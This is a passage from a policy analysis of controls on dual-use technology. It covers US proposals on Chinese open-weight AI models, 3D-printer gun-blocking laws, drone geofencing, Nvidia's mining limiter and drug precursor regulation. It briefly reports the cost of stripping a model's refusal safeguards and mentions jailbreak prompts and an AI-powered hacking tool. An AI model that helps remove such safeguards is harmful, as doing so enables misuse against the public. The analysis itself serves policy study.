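The joint report of 20 November 2026 makes 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, and Bot Mutiny describe the main ones. The two committee chairmen want the government to:

- start an American open-weight initiative
- set a standard for recording where models come from
- create an AI "bill of materials", a list of the models and other components inside a product
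- bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure
- test Chinese models systematically.

The chairmen also asked President Trump to give American developers of open models access to federal computing and to have agencies use their products, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. These requests fit the report's finding that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and good. A cheaper American alternative could reduce the use of Chinese models without anyone policing downloads.

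These recommendations mainly address dependence on China and weaknesses in the models, and would do little about deliberate misuse. A bill of materials lists what is in the software a bank buys, but someone attacking the bank doesn't have to provide one. The American initiative could even make misuse slightly easier by making more capable open models available. The House Homeland Security Committee itself points to breaches at several large South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The threat of losing a federal contract would not deter such an attacker.

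### Moonshot's licence as private control

Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Meta's Llama licence has long had a comparable clause for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Moonshot's motive is presumably commercial, since companies that host K3 compete with its own paid service.

If the clause can be enforced at all, it can be enforced against large hosts, because there are few of them and they must advertise the models they offer. They also have a reason to stay on good terms with Moonshot, which decides how they get its next model. A developer could use the same kind of agreement to require hosts to check their customers and watch for abuse. However, the clause doesn't cover a criminal who runs the model privately, and it may not cover a small host.

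Its legal basis is also uncertain. Chae and colleagues think that model weights probably don't qualify for copyright, which normally requires a human author. American courts are often sceptical of terms that a user never clearly accepted. A signed agreement with a host removes most of that doubt, at least for that host. Developers that use permissive licences have less control. Of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues surveyed, 223 used one such licence, Apache 2.0.

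The clause could make American sanctions more effective. If a large host needs an agreement with Moonshot to offer K3, and sanctions forbid that agreement, the host may have to stop offering the model even though the file remains public. Sanctions would have much less effect on a model under Apache 2.0, because a host needs no agreement to offer it.

### Who would be stopped

Download sites have the most influence over casual users. Few of these users would strip a model's safeguards themselves, even at a cost of $4,400, the House report's figure for cutting the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3 and 6%. They depend on someone more skilled to publish an altered version where they can find it. A site can make such versions harder to find by removing them or leaving them out of its search results. Some casual users will then give up, while others will look on another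 site or find a prompt that gets round the original model's safeguards.

Companies would be the most likely to obey a legal restriction, because they have lawyers and customers and want to stay in business. Many could also switch models without much trouble. DoorDash told the House committees that it could take up to six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system, but most other uses could be moved almost immediately. However, as Amodei argued, legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the bad actors, so restricting them would reduce the use of Chinese models far more than it reduced crime.

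A determined group needs only one copy. At 4 bits per weight, even Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up only about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. At 100 megabits per second, a common speed for a home connection, the download takes about 31 hours. Running the model is much harder, but a download site has no control over that.

A site's download figures might not show this difference. To use invented numbers, suppose 1,000 people want an altered model. Of these, 950 are casual users, and 60% of them give up when a site removes the model. The other 50 are determined, and all of them find another copy. The removal stops 570 people, or 57% of the total, but the site would see the same fall in downloads whether the determined 50 were hobbyists or the people responsible for most of the harm.

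## Can a machine be made to refuse? Gun-blocking printers and drone limits

A gun file does no harm until someone prints it, so a regulator might control the printer. In 2026 New York and California passed laws intended to make new 3D printers reject gun parts. A control inside the machine would apply to every job, regardless of the user or the source of the file. The drone maker DJI and the chip designer Nvidia had already tried similar controls, and their experience gives some idea of what to expect.

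### How a printer could recognise a gun part

Printing starts with a 3D model, a file that describes an object's shape. A program called a slicer cuts the model into horizontal layers and converts them into code. The printer's firmware, its built-in software, follows that code to print the object layer by layer.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Firearms* (2026), an analysis of a June draft of California's law, describes two places to run a check. The slicer could examine the model, and the printer would then accept jobs only from an approved slicer. Or the printer's firmware could examine the code as it arrives. Checking in the slicer is easier because the model describes a whole object, while the code is a long list of movements from which software would have to reconstruct the shape. But a printer that accepts only one slicer ties its owner to one company's software.

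Either way, the software would compare each job with a library of known gun parts and block anything too similar. Looking for exact copies would miss even slightly altered designs, so supporters of the laws want software that compares shapes, dimensions and other structural features. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, likens this to a phone app that identifies a tree from a photo, according to ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026). Julian Chultarsky, who works for Physna, which develops such software, says shape search is mature and "ready to be applied to this problem".

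Physna has a product to sell, and its technology has mostly been used for easier tasks, such as searching parts catalogues. An engineer can ignore a wrong match in a catalogue search, but a printer that makes the same mistake stops someone's work.

The software also needs a threshold for how closely a design must resemble a gun part before it is blocked. A strict threshold would miss altered designs, while a loose one would block harmless objects, since many gun parts resemble parts of other products. In *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, Stevenson (2026), who writes about 3D printing for the trade site Fabbaloo, gives the example of a hand drill. Better software could reduce both kinds of error, but at any given quality, catching more altered designs means blocking more harmless objects.

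False alarms matter a great deal because gun parts must be a tiny share of what people print. Suppose that one job in 10,000 is a gun part, and that the software catches 95% of gun parts and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. In a million jobs, it would block 95 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless objects, so fewer than one block in 100 would be correct. For about half of the blocks to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.01%. These figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones. The Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Firearms* (2026), a second analysis of the June draft, reports that the committee's staff could not find any performance standard for such software.

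### Why banknotes are easier

Alvin Bragg, the Manhattan district attorney, campaigned for New York's law and compares it to the way commercial printers won't print American currency, according to ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026). Colour copiers have recognised banknotes for decades. Many central banks print a pattern of small rings on their notes, and a copier that detects the rings will not copy the note. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, spotted the pattern in 2002 and named it the EURion constellation because he found it on euro notes and it reminded him of Orion. Photoshop and some other image programs use a different detector, which a group of central banks supplies.

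But central banks put the rings there so that machines can find them, and the designer of a printable gun has no reason to add a mark. The few issuers of banknotes also change their designs only every several years, so a copier made today will still recognise most notes in circulation when it wears out, whereas people publish new gun designs all the time.

A counterfeit also has to look like a real banknote, so the counterfeiter can't change the design much, whereas a gun part only has to work. False alarms cause little trouble with banknotes, because hardly anyone has a good reason to make a full-size colour copy of one and few other documents carry the same rings. Even with these advantages, the system mainly deters casual counterfeiters, since professionals have other ways to print money.

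### The laws in New York and California

New York's requirement became law on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). California's bill, AB 2047, became law on 26 September. Neither law imposes any requirements on printers on sale today.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | 3D printers, and machines that cut objects from a digital design | 3D printers |
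| What they must block | Guns, unfinished frames, other major parts, and parts that turn a gun into a machine gun | Guns, and devices that turn a gun into a machine gun |
| Who sets the standard | A state agency, after advice from a working group | The state justice department, after ASTM International publishes a standard |
| If the technology is not feasible | No rules until the working group decides that it is | No rules, and the duty to keep checking for a standard can lapse in July 2029 |
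| When the sales rule might begin | 2029 or later | By about 2031 if ASTM publishes in 2028, or never |
| Exceptions | Buyers with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence | Printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry |

New York's statute, *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026), sets a series of deadlines. The state has 90 days to convene the working group, which then has a year to make recommendations. If the group finds the technology feasible, the state has another nine months to issue rules, and the ban on selling printers without the technology starts a year after that. These periods add up to about three years.

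The same statute lets the state build a library of gun files, including scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with printer manufacturers and software companies. The library would make the software better at recognising new designs. It would also be an unusually complete collection of files that other laws try to keep out of circulation, so a leak could be serious. The state must set up safeguards against unauthorised access, and nobody who receives the files may pass them on.

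The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), which contains the sales ban, lets the attorney general go to court to stop unlawful sales. A company that counts as a member of the gun industry can also face a penalty of $5,000 for each product it sells unlawfully.

California's legislators began with a much firmer plan. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) tracks the bill's versions, which moved the deadline for the state's guidance from July 2027 to January 2028 and then to September 2028. In August 2026, legislators dropped the fixed deadline. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), requires the state's justice department to check every quarter, starting by July 2027, whether ASTM International has published a standard for gun-blocking technology. ASTM is a private organisation that develops technical standards by consensus.

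Besides being published, the standard must show that the technology is feasible. The department would then have up to two years to publish its own requirements, and the sales rule would begin a year later. The Public Safety Committee's staff heard in June that ASTM expected to publish the standard a few months before September 2028. On that schedule, California's rule could begin as late as 2031. Manufacturers often help write ASTM's standards, so the companies the law would regulate may have some influence over whether it ever applies to them.

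Between June and the final vote, legislators also removed a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation and a provision that made it a crime to disable the blocking technology in order to make guns. The final text sets no penalty of its own. Legislators also removed an exemption for printers sold only to aerospace, biomedical and engineering companies, which is why Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* describes the bill as weaker but wider. The department can still add exceptions.

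### What happens to existing printers

Both laws regulate sales but not possession, so people can keep using printers they already own. Whether they can resell them is less clear. California's June draft exempted private sales of older printers, but the enacted law does not. Once its sales rule takes effect, it will be unlawful to "sell, offer for sale, or transfer for consideration" a printer without approved technology. Read literally, this would stop a hobbyist from selling a ten-year-old printer but not from giving it away. New York's wording is at least as broad, since it covers anyone who sells or delivers a printer.

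Neither state is likely to spend much effort on second-hand sales between neighbours, so the number of existing machines is a serious limit. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, told the Associated Press that the number of printers worldwide had grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million. Most buyers will have several more years to get one without blocking technology. In the measure used earlier, *s* would be close to zero when a sales rule began and would rise only as people replaced their printers.

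### The case for blocking

Everytown for Gun Safety, the gun-control group that sponsored California's bill, argues that existing laws act too late. California already bans printing a gun without a manufacturer's licence and lets people sue those who distribute gun files. In a letter quoted by the Judiciary Committee, Everytown describes those laws as "prohibition and deterrence" and says that blocking would prevent the gun from being made. The California Police Chiefs Association makes the same argument and adds that the bill would not affect ordinary uses of printers.

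Everytown's best evidence concerns young people. Police found 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns and two printers in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose, according to Everytown for Gun Safety's *California Legislature Passes Groundbreaking Legislation to Stop 3D-Printed Guns* (2026). In another case, investigators suspected a 16-year-old student in San Diego of supplying firearms. Bragg says some teenagers in New York told prosecutors they had started with YouTube videos about shooting games, and YouTube then showed them instructions for making guns. A blocker might stop a teenager who comes across printed guns this way and owns an ordinary printer.

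Everytown's statistics are harder to interpret. It reports that police recovered about 1,000% more printed guns in major cities in 2024 than in 2020, but an increase that large usually means the starting number was small. American police sent federal authorities nearly 27,500 privately made guns in 2023, up from about 1,600 in 2017, but the Justice Department's report doesn't specify how many were printed.

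Everytown also says the technology already exists. Software that compares shapes does exist, but the legislators who voted for both laws were unsure enough about its accuracy to make the sales rules depend on a later finding that it can work.

Supporters hope for effects outside the two states. A manufacturer might find it cheaper to put the technology in every printer than to make separate models for New York and California. ABC7 New York reports that 3D printer manufacturers helped write New York's law, and Bragg hopes it will lead to "nationwide adoption". California's justice department may borrow from standards that another state has adopted, so New York's working group could shape both states' rules.

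### The case against

EFF, which supported Defense Distributed in court, argues that print blocking won't work and will hurt people who depend on printers, including hobbyists who repair household goods and companies that make prototypes and small batches of parts. A coalition of technology and civil rights groups told California's legislators that the software would block toys and film props but miss altered gun designs. The coalition also pointed out that unlicensed gun-making is already illegal in the state.

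They also object on privacy grounds. According to the coalition, printers lack the computing power to compare each job with a large and changing library, so they would have to send designs to the manufacturer's servers. A company would then have to share the design of an unreleased product with its printer's manufacturer to print it. More powerful printers could do the comparison themselves, but they would cost more and still need regular updates.

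EFF's *Print Blocking is Anti-Consumer* (2026) warns against giving companies an excuse to install code that owners can't change. A manufacturer required to protect its blocking software could use the same protection to shut out rival slicers or replacement parts, and say the law required it.

The Judiciary Committee also asked whether requiring particular software in a printer amounts to compelled speech, and thought the answer uncertain. The Third Circuit's ruling on gun files somewhat helps the states, though, because blocking software is mostly functional.

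The Association of 3D Printing supports the legislation, but Decker expects it to fail and calls it "more of a political statement than anything else". Stevenson goes further and argues that reliable detection is impossible, that ASTM will therefore never publish a standard, and that California's law is effectively dead.

That prediction may be wrong even if Stevenson is right about the technology, because a standard can allow for some errors. California's June draft would have required limits on both kinds of error but barred any requirement that the software catch every gun. ASTM could publish a standard for software that recognises the most popular designs and little else, and the state would then have to decide whether that made blocking feasible. Such software might stop many of the teenagers Everytown worries about, but it would do little against a trafficker who makes guns for a living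 and can keep an old printer running for years.

### DJI's geofencing

New York's budget act also created crimes of unlawful drone use, according to the New York State Assembly's summary. Drones are a useful comparison because built-in limits on them have already been tried. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the hobby drones sold in the United States, began using geofencing in 2013. Its drones compared their satellite position with a list of restricted areas, such as those around major airports, and would not take off or fly there.

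Software can recognise a place much more easily than a gun part. An airport has fixed coordinates, and a drone already has to track its position to hover steadily. DJI could also change the list on drones it had already sold. In January 2015 an off-duty government employee crashed a DJI Phantom on the White House lawn, and within days the company announced an update to keep its Phantoms from flying over much of the Washington area. Neither printer law requires anything similar for existing machines.

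Geofencing still blocked some permitted flights. Firefighters, building inspectors and news crews sometimes have permission to fly in restricted areas, but a drone's position doesn't show whether its flight is permitted. From 2016 DJI let users with verified accounts unlock some areas themselves, but required an application for the most sensitive ones. Some professional users complained about delays, and Autel, a rival manufacturer, advertised the lack of forced geofencing as a reason to buy its drones.

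On 13 January 2025 DJI ended the system in the United States. Its app now shows a warning based on official maps from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the pilot can continue. DJI said the change matched the FAA's view that the pilot is responsible for a flight, and that the authorities now had other tools. It had made a similar change in much of Europe a year earlier.

No American law had ever required geofencing, so DJI, after years of defending the system, could remove it with a software update without needing the government's approval. Brendan Schulman, a former head of policy at DJI, criticised the decision and expected it to most affect pilots who know little about airspace rules.

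Schulman's point reveals an important difference between drones and guns. Someone who flies into an airport's approach path is often careless or ignorant, and a drone that won't take off prevents the mistake. Printing a gun is nearly always deliberate. A built-in limit can therefore prevent much of the harm from drones even if a determined person can get round it, but determined people may account for most of the harm from printed guns.

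### Remote ID

The main tool DJI had in mind was Remote ID, a radio signal that broadcasts a drone's identity and position. It also broadcasts the location of the pilot's controller or, if the drone uses an add-on transmitter, its takeoff point. The FAA issued the Remote ID rule in 2021 and began full enforcement in March 2024. Remote ID makes the pilot easier to find but doesn't stop the drone from flying.

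Drones flown for fun are exempt if they weigh less than 250 grams. DJI and other companies sell popular 249-gram models that have good cameras and can fly several kilometres. A drone's weight gives a reasonable idea of how much damage it would do if it fell on someone, but it is a poor guide to whether the drone could spy on a neighbour or force a firefighting plane to land. Any numerical threshold encourages companies to make products just below it, and the thresholds for AI models, such as 10²⁶ training operations, could have the same effect.

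A drone's Remote ID signal is useful only if someone receives it and can act on it. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone app can read the drone's identifier, but only the authorities can match it to a registered owner. In June 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that police forces knew little about Remote ID or how to use it. The FAA was working on an interface that would let police look up a drone's registration, but had no plan or timetable for finishing it. Reports of a police interface appeared in January 2026, nearly two years after full enforcement began.

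There seems to be no reliable national figure for how many pilots comply with the Remote ID rule. A Remote ID receiver detects only drones that broadcast, so measuring compliance requires radar or another sensor that also detects those that don't. Until someone does this on a large scale, the FAA can count registered drones but can't determine what share of flights comply.

### Foreign drones and home-built ones

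In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving new foreign-made drone models and important foreign parts. Nearly every device that transmits by radio needs the FCC's approval before anyone can sell it in the United States, so the agency can block the sale of products that have little to do with communications policy. Models it had already approved stayed on sale, and people could keep flying the drones they owned. In January 2026 the FCC made temporary exceptions for some drones, including those on a list approved by the Pentagon.

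The government's reasons were national security and dependence on China, not crime or careless flying. A new American drone could fly over an airport as easily as a Chinese one. The rule could slightly reduce misuse by raising prices, but it could also encourage people to keep older drones or build their own.

Home-built drones escape only some of these controls. Enthusiasts assemble them from a frame, motors, batteries and a small computer called a flight controller, which usually runs free software.

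- Geofencing never applied to them, because DJI's system worked only on DJI's drones.
- Remote ID does apply if the drone weighs 250 grams or more. The owner must add a transmitter or fly at one of the sites that the FAA has set aside for drones without one. But the FAA's production rules, which require manufacturers to build the signal in, exempt home-built drones, so compliance depends on the owner.
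- The FCC's limits cover new foreign flight controllers, motors and batteries, among other parts. They could eventually make building a drone more expensive, though parts already on the market remain available.

Building a drone takes time and some skill, and most casual pilots would rather buy one. While they lasted, the controls on manufacturers therefore covered most flights. They covered a smaller share of deliberate misuse, since someone planning an attack or a delivery to a prison has more reason to build a drone.

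### What the wildfire figures can show

Drones near wildfires are dangerous because firefighting aircraft fly low and may have to land until the drone has gone. Cal Fire, California's fire agency, reported 125 drone incursions for 2018 to 2024, or about 18 a year. A national count lists 218 sightings for 2025, the year DJI ended geofencing. Because the first count covers only California and the second covers the whole country, comparing them doesn't show whether incursions rose after geofencing ended.

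The figures don't support that. One covers a single state and the other the whole country, and a sighting may not be the same thing as a reported incursion. The year was also exceptional for Los Angeles, where the January fires accounted for 184 of the 218 sightings. Those fires drew national attention and burned beside a city of millions, including many drone owners.

Some of the flights also took place while geofencing was still on, because the fires started on 7 January, six days before DJI's announcement. The end of geofencing cannot explain the collision on 9 January, when a drone hit a Canadian firefighting plane over the Palisades fire and made a hole in its wing. The damage put the plane out of service for several days.

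Outside the Los Angeles fires, the national count for 2025 was 34 sightings. DJI's drones had geofencing for only the first twelve days of that year. The count doesn't look like a surge, but without earlier national figures collected in the same way, it can't show that removing geofencing was harmless. A fair test would compare the same areas before and after January 2025, use one method of counting, and record which drones were made by DJI.

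Reports of drones near airports have a similar weakness. The FAA has long received more than 100 a month, including in years when geofencing was on. Many are unconfirmed, and nobody knows how many there would have been without geofencing.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The closest precedent for an AI chip that blocks certain tasks is a graphics card made for video games. In early 2021 people were buying Nvidia's graphics cards in bulk to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid people for large amounts of repetitive calculation, and gamers couldn't find cards in the shops. In February Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. It later extended the limit to several other models.

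Nvidia had nearly every advantage in enforcing the limit. It designed the chip and wrote the driver, the software that lets a computer use the card, and it said that the chip, driver and firmware checked one another so that nobody could remove the limit. The limit targeted a single known algorithm that ran for days at a time and used the card's memory in a distinctive way. Games rarely do anything similar, so false alarms were unlikely. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to make the limit work, since it was selling separate processors to miners.

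The limit still didn't last. In March 2021 Nvidia itself released a test version of its driver that left the limit off for some users, apparently by mistake. Developers of mining software gradually recovered the lost speed, and by May 2022 the limited cards could mine at full speed. Extra speed earned miners more money, so skilled programmers had good reason to work on the problem, and miners only had to download the result. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, which removed the reason for the limit.

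Even so, it slowed Ethereum mining on those cards for over a year. Delaying the spread of a dangerous AI capability that long would be valuable, because open models trail closed ones by only months.

But harmful use of a language model would be much harder for an AI chip to detect, because it has no equivalent of the distinctive pattern of Ethereum mining. A chip could more easily enforce a limit on something it can measure, such as its location or the number of chips connected to it. It might also check for forbidden model weights, though fine-tuning and quantisation would change them, much as a small alteration changes a gun design.

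A chipmaker could avoid the problem of recognition by making chips that run only approved models, just as game consoles have long run only software signed by their makers. That would be a much stronger control, but it would stop a student from running a small model trained that morning. Many buyers would look for another chipmaker or keep their old cards.

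## Does control of physical inputs reduce harm? Chemical precursors and gun kits

A printer that someone already owns can keep making guns for years after a state restricts printer sales, but a drug maker has to buy more chemicals for every batch. Each purchase gives a regulator another chance to stop the sale or trace the buyer. Governments have controlled chemical precursors for decades, and researchers have measured the effects on drug markets well enough to suggest when such control works and how long the effects last. A newer American rule on gun kits offers a second test, because people who can no longer buy a kit may print a gun instead.

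### How precursor control works

Under a 1988 United Nations drug treaty, governments vote on which chemicals to add to a list of controlled precursors, and exporting countries can tell importing countries about a shipment before it leaves. The UN's drug commission added two fentanyl precursors in 2017 and three more in 2022.

National laws then put duties on the companies that handle listed chemicals. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) describes an early American example from 1989. Importers, exporters, manufacturers and distributors had to keep records and report losses and suspicious orders. They also had to give at least 15 days' notice of large imports and exports. Officials could suspend a shipment or bar a customer.

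The Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 limits how much cold medicine containing certain decongestants one customer can buy. Shops must keep the medicine behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check each buyer's photo identification, and write their name and address in a logbook.

The European Union's Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, covers chemicals that can be used to make home-made explosives. Members of the public may not buy the most dangerous ones above set strengths unless their country issues licences. A business customer must prove its identity and state its trade and intended use, and the seller keeps that information for 18 months. Sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. The regulation's warning signs include a buyer who can't explain what the chemical is for or insists on paying a large sum in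 cash.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member countries. It bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is on the treaty's three lists. The lists group chemicals largely by how much ordinary use they have, and determine which plants a country must declare and international inspectors may visit. Updates to the lists can come long after new weapons are developed. Soviet scientists developed the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s, but members added them to the lists only in 2019, the year after an attack with one in the English city of Salisbury.

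Checks on buyers don't stop theft, so some governments also regulate security where companies store chemicals. The American programme covered about 3,200 high-risk sites until Congress let it lapse on 28 July 2023. The agency in charge then lost its authority to require security plans, inspect sites or check workers' names against the terrorist watch list. More than a third of its earlier inspections had found at least one security gap. Nobody has tied an attack to the lapse, but the inspections that would have revealed weaker security also ended.

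### The 1995 closures

In May 1995 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two companies that may have supplied more than half of the precursors used to make methamphetamine in the United States. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, tracked prices, purity, hospital records and arrests before and after the shutdown.

The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Felony methamphetamine arrests fell by half, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

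The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months.

The closures probably caused most of this, given the timing. Hospital admissions linked to marijuana, heroin and cocaine did not fall, so a general change in drug use or hospital practice is an unlikely explanation. The early recovery is also what economists would expect when producers lose a supplier and need time to find another.

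A large initial drop can make the total benefit look larger than it is. If admissions fell by half and then recovered at a steady rate over 18 months, the closures would have prevented about four and a half months' worth of normal admissions. That is a good result from shutting two companies, but much less than a lasting halving would achieve.

### Which later controls worked

Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions and judged 14 of the interventions effective. These were both closures of rogue companies, five of the ten controls on wholesale trade and only seven of the 25 controls on retail sales.

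Much of this evidence comes from James Cunningham, a drug-policy researcher, and his collaborators. They modelled monthly figures to allow for trends and seasons, then tested whether the level shifted when a rule took effect. In most of the studies they also checked whether figures for other drugs, or for nearby states, shifted at the same time. The largest effects in the review include these:

| Control | Reported effect | How long it lasted |
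|---|---|---|
| US wholesale rules, 1989 | Heroin price up 93%, purity down 40% | 2 to 5 years |
| Closure of US suppliers, 1995 | Methamphetamine hospital admissions in California down 50% | Mostly gone within 18 months |
| US rule on a chemical used in making cocaine, 2006 | Cocaine price doubled, use in the past year down 32% | At least 7 years |
| Closure of a Mexican importer, 2007 | Methamphetamine use in the US in the past year down 35% | Still visible in 2014 |

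The review counts a federal law on precursor sales and the DEA's closure of the two suppliers as separate successes, but they probably overlap. The law tightened controls in August 1995, three months after the closures. Cunningham's team linked the law to a 48% fall in methamphetamine hospital admissions in California, while Dobkin and Nicosia linked the closures to a 50% fall, which is presumably much the same one.

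Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, compared the early findings with other data. In San Diego, the share of male arrestees testing positive for methamphetamine fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996, which supports the finding of an effect in 1995. The 1989 result looks weaker because emergency-room cases involving cocaine, heroin and marijuana fell at about the same time, during a crackdown on Colombian cocaine traffickers. Something other than the methamphetamine rules may therefore have reduced hospital visits.

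The cocaine result is the most surprising and the least certain. Giommoni points out that cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from a Colombian field to an American street, which makes an immediate effect on street prices hard to explain. Colombia also changed its strategy in 2006, and cocaine seizures there rose by 60% over the next three years. If the American rule caused a worldwide shortage of a necessary chemical, cocaine should have become scarcer in other countries too, but researchers have not yet tested this.

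Inconsistent start dates in the Mexican studies raise another doubt. In one of three studies, Cunningham's team dated the intervention to January 2005, when Mexico decided to strengthen its controls. In the other two, they used November 2005, when Mexico began cutting imports. The earlier date coincides with a sudden change in the data. Giommoni found no evidence of manipulation, but registering the date and method in advance would remove the suspicion that the date was chosen to fit the data.

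### Why limits at the shop counter did less

The 2005 American law mainly targeted people who bought cold medicine to make small batches of methamphetamine. By then large producers, increasingly in Mexico, supplied much of the market and did not need American pharmacies. Studies found no further drop in laboratory seizures in Oregon or Mississippi when the federal law took effect, though both states already had their own limits.

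State limits reduced the number of small laboratories. Giommoni and colleagues report that in one analysis of 35 states, police seized 36% fewer laboratories, but methamphetamine use, arrests and prices did not change. Mississippi went further in 2010 and required a prescription. Laboratory seizures there fell by half or more, but Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found no evidence of an effect on price.

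Fewer home laboratories still mean fewer fires, burns and contaminated houses, even if people use as much of the drug as before. But the rules also inconvenienced people with colds, and one study in the review found that theft and assault rose by about 3% after the rules took effect. Few researchers have weighed these drawbacks against the benefits. Reuter and Caulkins called for such a comparison in 2003, and Giommoni was still calling for research on side effects in 2024.

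### Where production went

A 2023 study by Freylejer and Orr, summarised by Giommoni and colleagues, provides the clearest measurement of displacement. State limits on cold medicine more than doubled the cost of making methamphetamine in the United States. Dealers responded by importing more from Mexico, where producers didn't face those limits. The imports removed between 62% and 83% of the price rise Americans would otherwise have seen. These figures describe prices rather than individual buyers, so they are not exactly equivalent to *r* in the earlier measure, but they suggest that displacement was high.

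Other countries had similar trouble. After the Czech Republic tightened its rules in 2009, traffickers bought precursors in neighbouring countries that had not tightened theirs. Petruželka and Barták (2020), in *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, found no fall in arrests or non-fatal poisonings. They also warn that precursor controls can let organised crime take over a market of small producers. In Canada, hospital admissions linked to methamphetamine rose by about 20% after each of two new rules, possibly because larger groups replaced small ones.

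Mexico then restricted the usual precursors itself, and producers changed their methods. Less potent methamphetamine then spread in the United States, as Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues discuss in *Mexico's precursor chemical controls*. For a while, the controls probably made each dose less harmful, even for people who kept using the drug.

Producers overcame that problem as well. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* reports that the price of a pure gram in DEA purchases fell from $152 to $66 between 2007 and 2015. According to the DEA's *CY 2023 Methamphetamine Annual Report* (2025), the seizures it profiled in 2023 averaged 95.5% purity, which is higher than the purity Dobkin and Nicosia found before the 1995 closures.

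When producers change methods, regulators also have new chemicals to list. Producers can buy a "pre-precursor", a chemical one step further back in the process, or a "designer precursor", a chemical created to avoid the lists. Designer precursors often have no legitimate use, so a government can ban whole families of them at little cost to industry. Pre-precursors are harder to ban because many have legitimate uses.

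A fall in precursor seizures does not prove that fewer precursors are reaching drug makers. *Methamphetamine precursors and laboratories*, from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), reports that the quantity of methamphetamine precursors seized worldwide fell by 85% between 2014 and 2024, while seizures of the finished drug tripled. Changes in reporting explain part of the difference, but production also moved to larger sites and to countries with weaker controls.

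### Did a fentanyl shortage cut overdose deaths?

American deaths from fentanyl and other synthetic opioids peaked at 76,000 in 2023, and the annual rate fell by more than a third by the end of 2024. If precursor controls caused much of that fall, they saved far more lives than any of the earlier controls.

Vangelov, Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, argue that a major disruption in supply explains much of the fall in American overdose deaths. They combined American and Canadian government data with discussions among drug users on Reddit. The purity of fentanyl powder fell, police reported fewer seizures, and users complained of shortages. Deaths also fell in Canada, which has different health policies but may depend on the same sources of precursors. Peter Reuter had questioned the early methamphetamine findings in 2003, so he is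 unlikely to have been biased towards precursor control.

The shortage is much more certain than its connection to regulation. Vangelov and colleagues describe the disruption as "possibly tied to Chinese government actions". Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026) calls it "likely linked" to tighter Chinese controls on precursors, which is a stronger claim. China and the United States resumed cooperation against drugs only in November 2023, months after deaths began to fall. China may have acted earlier on its own, but a conflict between traffickers could also have interrupted supply.

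Other researchers doubt that a national shortage explains the fall at all. Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, repeated the analysis for four regions of the United States. If purity drove deaths, deaths should have risen when purity rose. Purity rose from 12.8% to 25.8% between July 2022 and September 2023, but the death rate fell by 45% in the Midwest, 20% in the Northeast and 15% in the South, and rose by 9% in the West.

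Purity then dropped to 11.2% by September 2024, and death rates fell by 44% to 49% in every region. To test whether the two declines were likely to be related, Dasgupta and colleagues compared national deaths with inflation and consumer confidence, neither of which directly affects an overdose. Both had a stronger simple correlation with deaths than fentanyl purity did. Many things changed steadily as the country recovered from the pandemic, so a correlation between any two of them is weak evidence that one caused the other.

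Some of the rise and fall in "national" purity may also come from a change in which samples the DEA tested. In 2023 and 2024 the agency concentrated on large wholesale seizures, which tend to be purer than what people buy on the street.

This is a serious objection to using the DEA's purity series as proof of a shortage, but it doesn't rule one out. The two periods had only 15 and 12 monthly observations, so the analysis could easily have missed a real effect. Dasgupta and colleagues accept that local changes in supply probably affect local deaths. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions*, which doesn't depend on police seizures, also reports falling fentanyl levels in people starting treatment, although some of the fall might be due to people using less of the drug.

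Several other explanations remain plausible. More people had access to treatment and to naloxone, a medicine that reverses an opioid overdose. Many users had switched from injecting to smoking, and fewer people were starting to use opioids. *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* cites a model from 2022, before anyone had proposed a supply shock, that predicted opioid deaths would peak in 2023.

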